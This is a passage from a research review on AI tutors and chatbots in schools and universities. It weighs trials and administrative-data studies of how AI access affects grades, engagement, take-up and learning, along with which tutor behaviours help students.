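Unlike most institutions, the University of Maryland ran a randomized trial before giving its AI tutor to all 40,000 students. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, describes the trial, which involved 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in autumn 2025. Fifteen of the instructors were chosen by lottery to add the tutor to their course websites. The others taught the same or similar courses without it.

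The tutor ran on GPT-4o and retrieved information from the readings, slides and other material that each instructor selected. By default it answered questions directly. Instructors could set it to guide students towards an answer instead, but only two had that setting on at the end of the term. Most students therefore had something close to a general-purpose chatbot with access to their course material.

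When instructors with and without the tutor taught the same course, access to it lowered final grades by 0.37 SD. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 SD, which was not significant at the usual 5% level. In the same-course comparisons, access also lowered recorded participation in online activities, such as quizzes, discussions and assignments, by 0.90 SD. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to college as for other students.

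But only about 15% of the students with access used the tutor even once, a figure missing from the paper's abstract. Bartanen (2026), an education professor, pointed this out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* About 40% of the students who used the tutor had a single session, and most of the use came from one or two science and technology courses, near exam dates. Bartanen argued that with so little use, one would expect no effect at all.

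The arithmetic supports him. If the tutor affected only the students who used it, the loss per user would be:

0.37 SD ÷ 0.15 ≈ 2.5 SD

A loss of that size would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 1st percentile, which is implausible for a tool that many users opened once. The 15% share of users is for all the courses, but the 0.37 SD estimate is for only the matched ones, where the share may differ. The estimate for all the courses still implies a loss of 1.9 SD per user.

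If the fall in grades was real, most of it must have come from students who never opened the tutor. Even if each user had lost 0.5 SD, a very large effect, users would account for less than 0.08 of the 0.37 SD fall. The other 85% of students would have to have lost an average of about 0.35 SD.

Liu and colleagues suggest that access changed how students took part in their courses. In their survey, students who used the tutor were more likely than classmates who didn't to report asking the instructor fewer questions and sending fewer messages. Of students' requests to the tutor, 73.8% were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% were for feedback on their own work. This could plausibly explain how the tutor harmed its users, but not a loss among students who had access and didn't use it.

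That would have required a change that affected the whole class. Students might have taken an official tutor on the course page as a sign that AI was acceptable in that course, and more of them might have done the quizzes with ChatGPT. Instructors might have expected the tutor to handle questions and made themselves less available. Either could have happened, but students at Maryland already had ChatGPT, and one more link on a web page seems a small change to have lowered a whole class's grades by a third of an SD.

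Chance differences between instructors are a simpler explanation. With 15 instructors on each side, and fewer in the matched courses, a few strict graders in the tutor group could noticeably lower its average. Measured participation is especially sensitive to the instructor because it depends on how many quizzes and discussions the instructor puts online. Statistical methods that allow for such differences become unreliable with few groups, as the reanalysis of the Turkish high-school trial showed. The trial across 19 universities, which also had few classes, estimated a gain of 0.32 SD, an effect almost as large in the opposite direction.

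Bartanen wrote that the findings "lack face validity" and that one could reasonably dismiss them because of the low use alone. That goes slightly too far, since access to a tool can affect people who don't use it, but he is right that the trial does not show AI tutoring lowering grades. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, published in October 2026, Liu and colleagues wrote that a tutor may "displace" engagement with existing activities, while a conference version uses "reduce". "Reduce" is safer, because a tool that 85% of students never opened can hardly have replaced their coursework.

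Low take-up is the best-supported finding. Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost, who co-wrote the paper, said the study had produced no clear findings (Palmer, 2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*). The university has put the wider rollout on hold.

### Teachers with an AI assistant

AI that only teachers use can also affect their students. This matters for national programmes because they often include accounts for teachers, as Estonia's does. Alp Sungu, who had worked with Bastani on the Turkish trial, tested such a tool with the psychologist Angela Duckworth and other colleagues in a chain of private schools in Türkiye in spring 2025. Barshay (2026) describes the experiment in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*.

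In a trial with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 middle and high school students, a lottery gave some of the teachers a ChatGPT-based assistant adapted to the national curriculum. Over ten weeks, those teachers used it mainly to produce lecture notes, assignments and exams. Their students enjoyed class less than the comparison group did, and found it less interesting and less important. The differences were modest, and larger for students whose teachers had already used AI heavily.

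Average achievement did not change. But among teachers whose students had lower marks before the experiment, the students of those with AI assistance became less confident and did worse on externally marked standardized exams. Sungu suspects that good teachers treat the AI's output as a first draft while weaker ones hand it out unchanged, and that material without the teacher's own voice is duller.

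Nobody observed the lessons or examined the material, so this explanation is a guess. Low marks are a rough sign of weak teaching, since they may reflect weaker students. Effects found in a subgroup are also more likely to be due to chance. Teachers in the comparison group could use any other AI tool, so the trial measured the effect of adding an official assistant to whatever they already did, which is what a ministry needs to know when deciding whether to buy one.

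The fall in motivation is the more worrying result when it comes to dependence, because students who find a subject dull and unimportant have more reason to let a chatbot do their homework. The trial did not measure whether students did so.

### How the offer affects take-up

These programmes measured take-up in different ways, so their figures are only roughly comparable. But the figures do suggest that how a school offers a tutor affects how many students use it.

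| AI tutor | How students got it | Take-up |
|---|---|---|
| Iti, Estonia | Free account | 29% of invited students used it in May 2026 |
| Maryland tutor | Link on the course website | About 15% used it at least once in a term |
| Unnamed reading tutor | Planned sessions, two a week | 53–61% of children without a helper ever used it |
| Goblins, Arizona | Teachers assigned problems | About half solved at least two problems a week |
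| Khanmigo, Tennessee | Compulsory practice, optional chat | 96% tried it; the median student used it after few mistakes |

Students were more likely to try a tutor that was part of required work. The reading tutor is a partial exception. Students often did not use it even when sessions were planned, so a timetable helps only if someone makes sure they follow it.

In the Goblins study, teachers chose the maths problems and could upload their own. Students could get help by typing, drawing on a virtual whiteboard or talking to a cartoon version of their teacher, in English, Spanish or several other languages. Jing Liu, who led both this study and the Maryland trial, thinks the option to talk helped the tutor reach English learners and students with disabilities, according to Barshay. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher at the end of the year than similar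 students who used Goblins less or not at all. Students were not assigned to Goblins by lottery, so the difference may arise because keener students used it more. The study also had the five percent problem, since most students used Goblins too briefly.

*A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning* found that marketing students with a tutor based on their course material did no better than those without one. Students who used the tutor more also did no better than those who used it less.

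How students use an AI tutor may matter more than how many of them use it. Sebastian Gallegos tested this in a university course with its own chatbot by giving some students guidance on how to use it to learn for the final exam. They began to use it more like a tutor, and their exam scores rose by 0.21 SD and their chance of passing by 12 percentage points.

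## School and university records since ChatGPT

Students who ignore an official tutor may still use ChatGPT for homework every evening, and researchers running a trial can't observe that use. To study its effects, researchers have turned to records that schools, universities and software companies were already keeping when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

Study times and scores change for many reasons, so simply comparing 2021 with 2025 proves little. The usual solution is to compare work that students can easily hand to a chatbot with work that they can't, before and after ChatGPT's release. If the average time on word problems falls from 240 to 180 seconds, and the time on graph problems from 240 to 230, then something has probably sped up both by 10 seconds. The other 50 seconds are the estimated effect of chatbots:

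estimated effect = change in easily outsourced work − change in other work

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It removes the effect of anything that changes both kinds of work equally, but it fails if something other than chatbots began to affect one kind more than the other at about the same time.

### Maths practice and placement tests

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to records from ALEKS, an adaptive maths program that more than four million students use each year. The records cover 3.2 million attempts at problems from fifth grade to college algebra, made between summer 2015 and summer 2025. A student can paste an ALEKS word problem into a chatbot and copy the answer back within seconds. Graph problems are harder to give to a chatbot, because the student has to read a plot on the screen and draw the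 answer with the program's tools.

After ChatGPT's release, older students spent less and less time on word problems, while their time on graph problems stayed about the same. The table gives the relative change after eleven quarters.

| Students | Time on word problems, relative to graph problems | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −1% | −9% to 7% |
| Middle school | −9% | −15% to −3% |
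| High school | −31% | −37% to −25% |
| College | −27% | −34% to −19% |

The differences by age fit the idea that students were using chatbots, since older students do more of their work alone.

Working faster could mean that students had become better at word problems. Rismanchian and colleagues tested this with a placement test that over 400 American colleges use to decide which maths course a new student can take. In 12.2 million answers, students who took the test unsupervised became 12% faster on word problems relative to graph problems, while supervised students did not become faster. If students had become more efficient, they would have been faster in both settings.

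The placement test also gives some evidence on learning. Students usually take it once at home, practise on ALEKS and then take it again. The program adapts most questions to the student's level but picks one in 30 at random, so scores on those random questions can be compared over time. In 6,698 answers to them from supervised tests between 2020 and 2025, the odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25% relative to graph problems. In unsupervised tests, those relative odds rose by 85%.

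Odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one. A student who gets 80% right has odds of 4 to 1, and cutting those by a quarter gives 3 to 1, or 75% right. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* describes a fall from about 80% to 60%, which would cut the odds by more than 60%. The estimated loss is much smaller than that. It is also uncertain, with a confidence interval for the cut in odds that runs from 2% to 44%. The practice times and test scores come from different groups of students, so nobody knows whether the students who rushed their practice were the ones who later did badly.

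The result also matters for practice software that doesn't do students' homework for them, because they can still get the answers from a chatbot. ALEKS uses each answer to choose what the student should learn next. If the answers came from a chatbot, the program credits the student with skills they don't have and moves on to harder material. A rule that counts three correct answers in a row as mastery has the same weakness, because a student can paste in all three.

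### Grades at a Texas university

In *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, Chirikov (2026) studied 507,076 course enrolments at a large public university in Texas. He followed 319 courses every autumn from 2018 to 2025. He measured each course's exposure to AI as the share of required tasks in its August 2022 syllabus that involved writing or coding. Almost all of these tasks were writing.

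After ChatGPT's release, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points more in a course made up entirely of writing and coding tasks than in one with neither. Such tasks made up 24% of the average course, which implies an extra rise of about 3 points. Across all the courses, the share of As rose from 44% in 2022 to 48% in 2025.

The increase was concentrated in courses where homework counted for more than 30% of the grade. The effect of AI exposure on the share of As was 16 points larger in those courses than in the others, where there was no detectable effect. One would expect this pattern if students were handing in work that a chatbot had written or improved, which they could not do in a supervised exam.

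These results show that grades became less informative. An employer could once learn something from the difference between a good writer's A and a weaker writer's B+, but if a chatbot polishes both writers' essays, both may get an A. The Texas pattern looks much like this, with more As, fewer A−s and B+s, and little change in the share of Ds and Fs. Chirikov cites a study by Hausman and colleagues that found grades similarly rose and narrowed in range at an Israeli university, in courses that relied on take-home assignments rather than in-class exams.

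But Chirikov's results don't show whether students learned less. The weaker writer would get the same A whether they learned as much as in 2021, more, or hardly anything. Finding out would require testing the students without AI.

### Homework and exams in a Chinese county

A separate study, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), estimates much larger losses in learning. It followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China from September 2022 to June 2025. It compared students rather than types of work, measuring how scores changed among students who had started using generative AI and among those who never had. In a survey at the end of the period, students reported the month in which they had first used it, and about 80% had started by then.

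Within about six months, the new users' homework scores rose by 18% and their time per assignment fell from 64 to 45 minutes. Their scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20%. Students who had been using AI for at least two years scored 18% lower on the college entrance exam and 24% lower on the high school entrance exam.

Most of the harm was among students who appeared to be outsourcing their homework. After more than five months of use, 81% of users finished assignments faster than the fastest non-users. Users who spent as long on assignments as non-users did about as well as them in exams. This fits the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, in which supervision kept study time the same for both groups and AI did not reduce learning.

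The direction of these results is plausible, but their size is hard to believe. Monthly exam scores fell by 1.4 SD. That figure is large partly because scores averaged over seven to nine subjects vary less between students, which makes any change look larger in SD. In maths alone the loss was 0.84 SD, still more than four times the loss in the Turkish trial. The students also gave up only two to three hours of homework out of more than 40 hours of study a week. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that homework is especially valuable practice and that students probably outsourced other tasks too.

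The timing is a bigger problem. The estimated losses were largest, at about 25%, in early 2023, among students who said they had started using AI the previous autumn. Some of them gave October 2022 as their starting month, before ChatGPT existed, and Doubao, one of the most popular chatbots in the county, didn't come out until August 2023. It isn't clear what these students could have used to do their homework. Strömberg and colleagues argue that students didn't report starting later than they really did, because their scores weren't already falling before the reported date. That doesn't explain how tools that were barely available could have caused such large losses.

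### Rival explanations

Each study rules out some alternatives to chatbots better than others.

| Rival explanation | ALEKS | Texas grades | Chinese county |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pandemic | Unlikely for study time, possible for test scores | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Changes to courses or software | Unlikely | Partly ruled out | Unlikely |
| Changes in grading | Ruled out | Partly ruled out | Unlikely |
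| Changes in students' own lives | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |

There is strong evidence that the pandemic does not explain the change in study time on ALEKS. The records begin well before the pandemic, and leaving out the quarters it disrupted most barely changes the estimates. McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS and employs four of the study's five authors, did not add AI help to the program, and the software marks every answer the same way.

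The ALEKS test scores are less conclusive because those records begin only in mid-2020. Students who entered college in 2025 were younger when schools closed than those who entered in 2021. If the closures harmed their reading more than their understanding of graphs, their scores on word problems would have fallen even without chatbots. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that the rise in unsupervised scores rules out such explanations. But students whose skills are weaker for any reason can still paste a question into a chatbot during an unsupervised test. The rise is good evidence that students use chatbots on these tests, but it doesn't establish why they do worse without them.

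In Texas, neither leaving out autumn 2020 nor adjusting for changes of instructor affected the result. More generous grading is harder to exclude. Grades didn't rise in exam-heavy courses, which suggests that instructors in writing courses hadn't simply become more lenient. But many exam-heavy courses may grade on a curve, giving a fixed share of students an A, in which case neither leniency nor better learning would show up in their grades. Chirikov also found no significant rise in As in courses with many oral presentations, where AI is less useful, but this adds little because the estimate is compatible with a rise of more than 13 points.

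The Chinese study compares students in the same period, so the pandemic and curriculum changes should have affected both users and non-users. Exams with the same questions across the county showed similar losses, so changes in teachers' grading are an unlikely cause. Something in a student's life could still have led them both to start using AI and to do worse at school. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* gives the example of parents who leave to work elsewhere. Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five non-users ever had a fall as large as the average user's. Such events are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but they could explain part of it.

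The comparison of word and graph problems will also become less useful. Current AI agents can operate a browser, so students can increasingly give them graph problems too. If students do, the gap between the two kinds of problem will shrink even if students are learning less from both.

### How often students say they use chatbots

The best recent survey is part of PISA 2025, which tested more than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies (Cormann, 2026, *International launch of PISA 2025*). On average across OECD countries, 46% of 15-year-olds used chatbots at least once a week to help them learn (OECD, *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*). About one in five used AI for schoolwork almost daily (OECD, *Student school life and beyond*). Use also seems to be rising quickly. In a RAND survey of young Americans, the share using AI for homework rose from 48% to 62% in ten months (cited in Columbia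 University's *aiX Weekly*, 2026).

In most countries, students who used chatbots for specific tasks, such as drafting or summarising texts, had lower science scores than those who did not. But students who used them weekly for general help with learning scored about as well as non-users. Neither result shows how using AI affected scores, because struggling students may turn to it more.

Surveys like this are better at measuring how often students use AI than what they use it for. A student who asks for an explanation and one who copies the answer can both truthfully say that a chatbot helps them learn. Students may also not count the AI answers above ordinary search results as AI use.

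Self-reports probably understate how much work students hand over to AI, because some students hide it. Rismanchian and colleagues cite surveys in which American high school students admitted to cheating about as often as before ChatGPT, although students of the same age were spending far less time on word problems in ALEKS. They also cite an earlier study of 70 undergraduates in which 20% appeared to rely heavily on AI for every written assignment in a philosophy course. More than half of the students with clear signs of AI use denied it, though some of those denials may have been true, since such signs can be wrong.

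### What an official tutor competes with

Governments are introducing AI tutors to students who already use chatbots. In Estonia, 58% of 15-year-olds used one at least weekly to help them learn, according to Estonian World's *Estonia remains among the world’s best education systems in PISA 2025*. They answered the survey before Iti, the official AI tutor, opened nationally.

A free official tutor has no price advantage over a free chatbot, and it is slower for a student who just wants to finish an assignment, as it was in the Turkish trial. Better explanations won't remove this disadvantage, but changing what schools reward might. The Texas results suggest that students gain little from outsourcing homework when it counts for little, and a student who expects a supervised exam has more reason to want an explanation.

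Students' use of other chatbots also affects what a trial of an official tutor can show. For example, students who use only ordinary chatbots might learn 0.10 SD less in a year than they would with no AI, while those with the official tutor might learn 0.04 SD less because it replaces some of their chatbot use. A trial would correctly find that the tutor raised scores by 0.06 SD, even though both groups learned less than they would have without AI. To interpret the result, a ministry would need to know how much outside AI each group used. It would also need scores from similar unassisted tests before and after chatbots spread, although a fall in those scores could have other causes.

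## Tutor behaviours that build or erode competence

Most trials of AI tutors compare students who have one with students who don't, so they can't show which of the tutor's behaviours matter. The guided tutor in the Turkish high-school trial differed from the general-purpose chatbot in several ways, any of which could explain why its users did better in the exam. Other trials come closer to isolating a single behaviour by comparing two versions of one tutor, or one tutor under two sets of rules. Most of these trials are small and short, and some of their results conflict with predictions from memory research.

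### One fractions problem, two conversations

Suppose an eleven-year-old has to work out 2/3 + 1/4 for homework and pastes the sum into a general-purpose chatbot. It replies, "Use 12 as the common denominator: 8/12 + 3/12 = 11/12." The student asks why 12, and the chatbot explains that it is the smallest number that 3 and 4 both divide into. The student types "ok thanks" and pastes in the next sum. Both replies are correct and clear, but the student only copied out 11/12. The chatbot worked out that the fractions needed a common denominator, found it, converted both fractions and added them.

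A guided tutor might begin by asking what the student gets for 2/3 + 1/4. The student adds the tops and the bottoms and types 3/7. The tutor asks whether 3/7 is more or less than a half, and the student types "less." The tutor asks the same about 2/3, and the student types "more," then "so it got smaller when I added??" The tutor agrees that this can't be right and asks what size of piece would fit exactly into both thirds and quarters. The student tries twelfths and gets 11/12. The tutor then sets 3/5 + 1/4 and stays silent unless the student makes a mistake.

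In a guided conversation, the student does the reasoning, but it takes several minutes longer, and a student who answers every question with "idk" will make no progress. The tutor asks for an attempt, responds to a particular mistake, withholds the answer and chooses the next problem. The evidence is better for some of these behaviours than for others.

### Giving answers

Research on retrieval predicts that a tutor that supplies answers will raise practice scores but lower later ones, as happened with the general-purpose chatbot in Türkiye. How much the tutor explains also matters. In a trial by Blasco and Charisi, described by Walker and colleagues, 122 high school students in Belgium and Spain used chatbots. Those whose chatbot explained its reasoning step by step did significantly better than those whose chatbot gave only the solution.

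A trial with American college students suggests that a tutor should sometimes give the answer. In *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 199 students work through 13 tasks on how pictures help people learn from text. Everyone had to submit an answer before getting feedback from GPT-5. One group then saw the correct answer with an explanation. The other group got encouragement and a hint, and saw the answer and explanation only if they continued to struggle.

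Students who saw the answer immediately averaged 11.24 on a 20-point test straight afterwards, while those who got hints first averaged 10.40, a gap of roughly 0.3 SD. The hint group found the feedback more encouraging and felt more independent, but also reported more mental effort. They submitted three or more answers on slightly more tasks, and students who often did this scored lower on the test. Cao and colleagues suspect that some were guessing until the program revealed the answer. That is plausible, although students who find the material hard would also need more attempts.

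The two groups differed in another way that may explain part of the gap. When participants got a task right the first time, the answer group still received an explanation of why it was right, while the hint group received praise and some advice. Eight of the 13 tasks were multiple choice, so participants who guessed correctly learned why only if they were in the answer group. The participants were adults, aged 32 on average, who were paid to take part online. The researchers did not test them again later, when the benefits of harder practice usually appear.

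Still, the result fits memory research better than it first seems to, because failed attempts help people remember an answer provided they then see it. Cao and colleagues also cite a review of 40 studies in which feedback with explanations worked better than feedback that only marked answers right or wrong. These findings suggest that a tutor should ask the student who typed 3/7 one pointed question, show the full method if that doesn't help, and then set a new sum for the student to solve alone.

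The benefits of a tutor's questions can also take time to appear. *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?*, a 2026 programming experiment, compared a tutor that asked guiding questions with one that helped students improve their requests to a chatbot. Students with the questioning tutor at first did worse on the tasks. By the final session, they had caught up on the tasks and were learning more, though they still rated their tutor lower. Students with the other tutor could copy its suggested requests straight into the chatbot, which probably made it more pleasant to use.

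General advice on how to study seems to add little. *Enhancing School Students' Self-Regulated Learning through Generative AI Support* (Fütterer, Bardach and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 241 German students in grades 7 to 9 studying physics or English. Some used standard ChatGPT, while others used a chatbot that added prompts about either learning strategies or why the material was useful. Neither kind of prompt significantly improved knowledge, effort or interest, according to Walker and colleagues, and the strategy prompts made the material seem less relevant to students. With three groups of perhaps 80 students each, the trial could easily have missed a gain of 0.2 SD. But the prompts left the chatbot's explanations unchanged, whereas the Turkish tutor's extra instructions concerned the exact problem on the screen.

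### Requiring an attempt and delaying help

If trying first strengthens memory, students who attempt a task before the AI helps should later do better alone. *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (Singh, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an online data science course at the University of Michigan. The 97 graduate students had to find the mistakes in someone else's program and write a hint for its author. One group worked alone, a second could look at a GPT-4 hint at any time, and a third wrote their own hint before seeing GPT-4's and revising.

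Students who tried first and then saw the AI's version wrote the best hints. Of their hints, 12.5% failed to identify any mistake, compared with 25% when students could consult the AI from the start and 45% when they had no AI. But about 39% of the students who revised made their hint worse in some respect. One student deleted a correct fix, possibly because GPT-4 had not mentioned it.

On the final test, which students took without AI, those who had worked alone averaged 5.70 out of 10, those who had tried first averaged 5.67, and those with AI on demand averaged 4.75. One would expect this order if early help reduces learning, but the differences could be due to chance. The analysis included only 55 students, and a misprint in the syllabus led some students to think the test was optional. The two hint-writing exercises were also a small part of a four-week course.

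Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo (2026), in *Access Timing as Scaffolding*, let software decide when to unlock a chatbot. They had trained the software on simulated students, rewarding it for giving access after a student had struggled and penalising it for giving access too early. In Barcelona, 105 university students read three short texts about social media and answered questions on them. They then did a group drawing activity and took an eight-point test without AI.

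| Chatbot access | Requests per student | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 11.3 | 4.03 |
| When the software allowed it | 2.5 | 5.11 |
| Never | 0 | 5.25 |

Students with timed access to the chatbot clearly did better than those with unrestricted access, but not clearly better than those with no chatbot. Since 43% of the students with timed access never used the chatbot, the gain may have come from using less AI rather than from getting it at the right moment. To separate the two, Rotter and colleagues would have needed another group whose chatbot opened just as rarely but at random times. They also assigned each of the nine sessions as a whole to one condition, so one unusually good or bad session could have affected the averages.

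A German experiment with 334 university students had the opposite result. As Walker and colleagues summarise it, students who could use a chatbot throughout a 25-minute study session learned more than those who had to wait ten minutes for it, and both groups learned more than students with only a textbook. However, waiting is a poor substitute for attempting the work first, and the delay cut students' time with the tool by 40%. Trials that delayed feedback on finished work also had conflicting results. The delay made no difference to German high school students' essays, but American adults wrote more complex programs after waiting.

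The case for asking students to try first still rests mainly on memory research. Trials with AI provide little support for a fixed waiting time.

### Responding to mistakes and requiring mastery

The largest trial of tutor design took place in Hamilton County, Tennessee, the same district as the Khanmigo trial. Oreopoulos and colleagues built a maths practice program called NUMI and tested it in spring 2026 with more than 6,000 students in grades 6 to 8. They expected an AI tutor to help most when students had a reason to use it. A mastery rule could give them one, because a student who gets an answer from the tutor still has to solve the next problem alone.

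Every student used NUMI for one class period of about 50 minutes. NUMI showed a short video, set exercises, marked the answers immediately and displayed a worked solution after a mistake. Half the students, chosen at random, also had an AI tutor. Two separate random draws determined whether each student had to get three answers in a row right before moving on or could move on after a single attempt, and which of two topics they practised.

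After a student's first mistake, the AI tutor took the student through the solution step by step, without waiting for the student to start a chat. Students could also click a button for help getting started, which brought up a question with two possible first steps, one correct and one based on a common misconception.

Without AI, the mastery rule led students to complete 4.6 more questions in the first in-class exercise and spend 6.7 more minutes on it. It also raised the share who answered three in a row correctly by 29 percentage points. But only about a quarter of the extra answers were right, partly because the rule kept struggling students on the exercise longest.

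The AI slowed students down, but those who had it recovered better from mistakes. Under the mastery rule, students with the tutor completed about three fewer questions in the first exercise than those without it. After a mistake, their next answer was 8.5 percentage points more likely to be right, and they needed about one fewer attempt to reach a correct answer, though this took nearly three minutes longer. The comparison of recoveries is less secure than the others because the AI also prevented some mistakes, so the students who still made them may have differed between the groups. The button for getting started also accounts for part of the advantage, but at least some of it seems to come from the help after the mistake.

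A week later the students took a test without AI, with two questions on the topic they had practised and two on the other topic. Among students under the mastery rule, 40.2% of those who had used the AI answered the question on the first exercise correctly, compared with 37.0% of those who had not. The two groups did almost equally well on the matching question from the topic they hadn't practised, as one would expect if the gain came from the practice.

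This gain of about three points is only marginally significant. If the AI had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 6 or 7 times in 100. Walker and colleagues overstate the result by calling it significant. The gain also comes from a single question that most students in both groups got wrong. Without the mastery rule, the AI made almost no difference, and the evidence for a benefit across all the practised material was too imprecise to be convincing.

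The three-point gain is still more interesting than its size suggests, because the comparison was demanding. Both groups had good practice software, so the gain is what the AI added to it, and practice was worth only about four points on a question of this kind. Website delays also interrupted some of the AI conversations early in the week, and results were better on days with fewer delays. But many students in the trial did not reach the later exercises. The trial covered only one lesson, and a tutor that takes up more of every lesson could leave a class behind by the end of a term.

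The mastery rule alone had no detectable effect on the test, despite the extra practice. Students can get three right answers in a row by knowing the method, but also by guessing or copying the pattern of the previous question. Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest checking again after a delay before the program marks a skill as mastered, which ASSISTments can already do.

### Offering help unasked

The Khanmigo trial showed that students rarely ask for help, so a tutor that starts the conversation should reach more of them. NUMI starts the conversation, and it did reach students. Those with both the AI and the mastery rule went through an average of 2.3 of its step-by-step explanations, and 42% typed at least one substantive message about the maths. The trial can't show how much the unrequested help contributed, because no group used a version of the tutor that helped only when asked.

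In a trial by Rai and colleagues, 90 beginners on an American programming course used a tutor that gave hints in the form of questions. The tutor stepped in when students in one group seemed to be struggling, but waited for students in the other group to ask for help. Walker and colleagues report no significant difference in how much the students' skills grew. The trial was too small to exclude a modest benefit, and university students who chose a programming course may be more willing to ask for help than seventh-graders in a remedial session.

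A tutor can also interrupt too much. *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics*, an experiment published in 2026, used software that watched students' written work and could comment without being asked. It checked 40 participants' pages 5,047 times and stayed silent after 96% of the checks, making about five comments per person. Almost all the comments pointed out or helped correct an error. Students seldom asked the tutor to find their mistakes, so the comments gave them feedback they would otherwise have missed. The experiment shows that software can intervene sparingly, but not that its interventions improve learning.

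### Choosing the next problem

Practice should work best when problems are neither too easy nor too hard. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a five-month Python course at ten Taipei high schools. The team included two researchers from the Turkish trial. All students had the same lectures and the same chatbot, which withheld answers until a student had made a substantial effort. The researchers randomly assigned each student either a fixed sequence of problems, from easy to hard, or a sequence that software adjusted to the student.

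Beginning programmers rarely get a problem right on the first try, often because of a typing error, so a record of right and wrong answers reveals little about their skill. The software therefore also used the number of serious attempts and the student's conversations with the chatbot. It treated asking what a line of code does as a better sign than asking for the answer. It then simulated possible sequences of problems and chose the next problem from four levels of difficulty.

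In June 2025 the students took a written exam with no devices. Among the 770 in the analysis, those with the adjusted order scored 0.15 SD higher (confidence interval roughly 0.02 to 0.28). Beginners gained about 0.22 SD, while students who already knew some Python showed no measurable gain. Chung and colleagues equate the average gain with as much as six to nine months of schooling. This conversion has the same weaknesses as the "two years" claimed in Nigeria.

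Both groups solved about the same number of problems. The gain was closely linked to time on the platform and the number of attempts, so well-chosen problems may have kept students working on each one for longer. Students with the adjusted order also had more productive conversations with the chatbot, even though both groups used the same one. The order of problems can therefore affect how students use a tutor, and designers who work only on the tutor's replies may overlook this.

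Practice software such as Mindspark has adjusted difficulty for years without a language model. Since the Taipei comparison group followed a fixed order, the trial can't show that analysing students' chats works better than those simpler methods. The students had also volunteered for a course that could strengthen their college applications. The Hechinger Report noted that many were highly motivated and had highly educated parents, and that the approach might work less well with students who are behind at school.

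### Teaching students how to use the tutor

If how students use a tutor matters, teaching them to use it well should help more than persuading them to use it. *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) reports two email experiments with about 300 students on a Chilean econometrics course. All the students could use a chatbot that Gallegos had built from ten semesters of course material.

Before the midterm, a third of the students received three emails that introduced the chatbot and encouraged them to try it. The share who used it rose by 11 percentage points from about half, but grades hardly changed. Before the final exam, half the students, chosen by a new lottery, received three emails on how to use the chatbot. These recommended working through problems step by step with it, asking it for practice questions and feedback, and checking its answers.

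The guidance produced the gain of about 0.2 SD on the final exam. Among students whose exams had both open and multiple-choice questions, scores improved only on the open questions, which required students to set out their reasoning. The guidance raised use by as much as the earlier encouragement had, so greater use alone is unlikely to explain the gain.

The contrast between the two experiments is less certain than it looks. The estimated effect of encouragement was 0.05 SD, but its confidence interval runs from about −0.17 to 0.28, so the true effect could be as large as that of guidance. The final exam also mattered more to students than the midterm. Practising with new questions is a form of retrieval practice, so advice to do it might have helped without a chatbot. Even so, three emails cost almost nothing, and a ministry could easily repeat the experiment with school students, who may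 need more than an email.

### Advising human tutors

AI can also improve teaching without talking to the student. J-PAL's *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States* describes Tutor CoPilot, which advises human tutors during online maths sessions. When a tutor asks for help, the program analyses the latest messages and suggests replies. The tutor can choose a strategy, such as simplifying the question or giving a similar problem, and edit the suggested reply before sending it.

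In spring 2024, researchers gave the program by lottery to about half of 783 tutors, who taught 1,013 students in grades 3 to 6. Students whose tutors had the program passed a short end-of-session test 66% of the time, compared with 62% for the others. Among students whose tutors had poor ratings from their employer, the gain was larger, from 56% to 65%.

The tutors' change in behaviour fits the prediction about making students think. According to Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes*, tutors with the program were 10 percentage points more likely to prompt students to explain their thinking. Tutors without it more often gave away a solution strategy or offered general encouragement. But the trial did not randomly assign guiding questions on their own, so other improvements in the tutors' replies could have caused the gain. The tests came at the end of each session, and J-PAL notes that the trial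 could not measure effects on the state maths exam.

Tutor CoPilot cost about $20 per tutor per year, in addition to the tutors' pay. Weaker tutors gained the most from it, the opposite of the pattern among Turkish teachers with an AI assistant. One likely reason is that it advised tutors on a particular student's difficulty during their conversation with that student, instead of producing materials in advance.

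### Withdrawing help over months

The assistance dilemma implies that a tutor should help less as a student improves, but none of the 52 studies that Walker and colleagues reviewed tested the effect of gradually withdrawing an AI tutor's help over a school year. The Taipei course lasted five months, but it adjusted the problems and left the chatbot's rules for giving help unchanged.

Memory research strongly supports bringing back old material after several weeks, but the review includes no test of an AI tutor that does this. It also includes no test comparing students who must explain a mistake before continuing with students who don't have to. These gaps matter because dependence, if it occurs, is likely to build up over months of ordinary use.

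| Behaviour | Likely effect on unassisted work | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the answer before an attempt | Harmful | Moderate: the Turkish trial is imprecise but fits memory research |
| Explaining the answer after a failed attempt | Helpful | Moderate: older feedback research and one short trial with adults |
| Requiring an attempt first | Probably helpful | Strong in memory research, inconclusive with AI |
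| Making students wait a fixed time for help | Unclear | Weak: trials disagree |
| Guiding students through their mistakes | Small gain when combined with a mastery rule | Weak to moderate: large trial, borderline result on one question |
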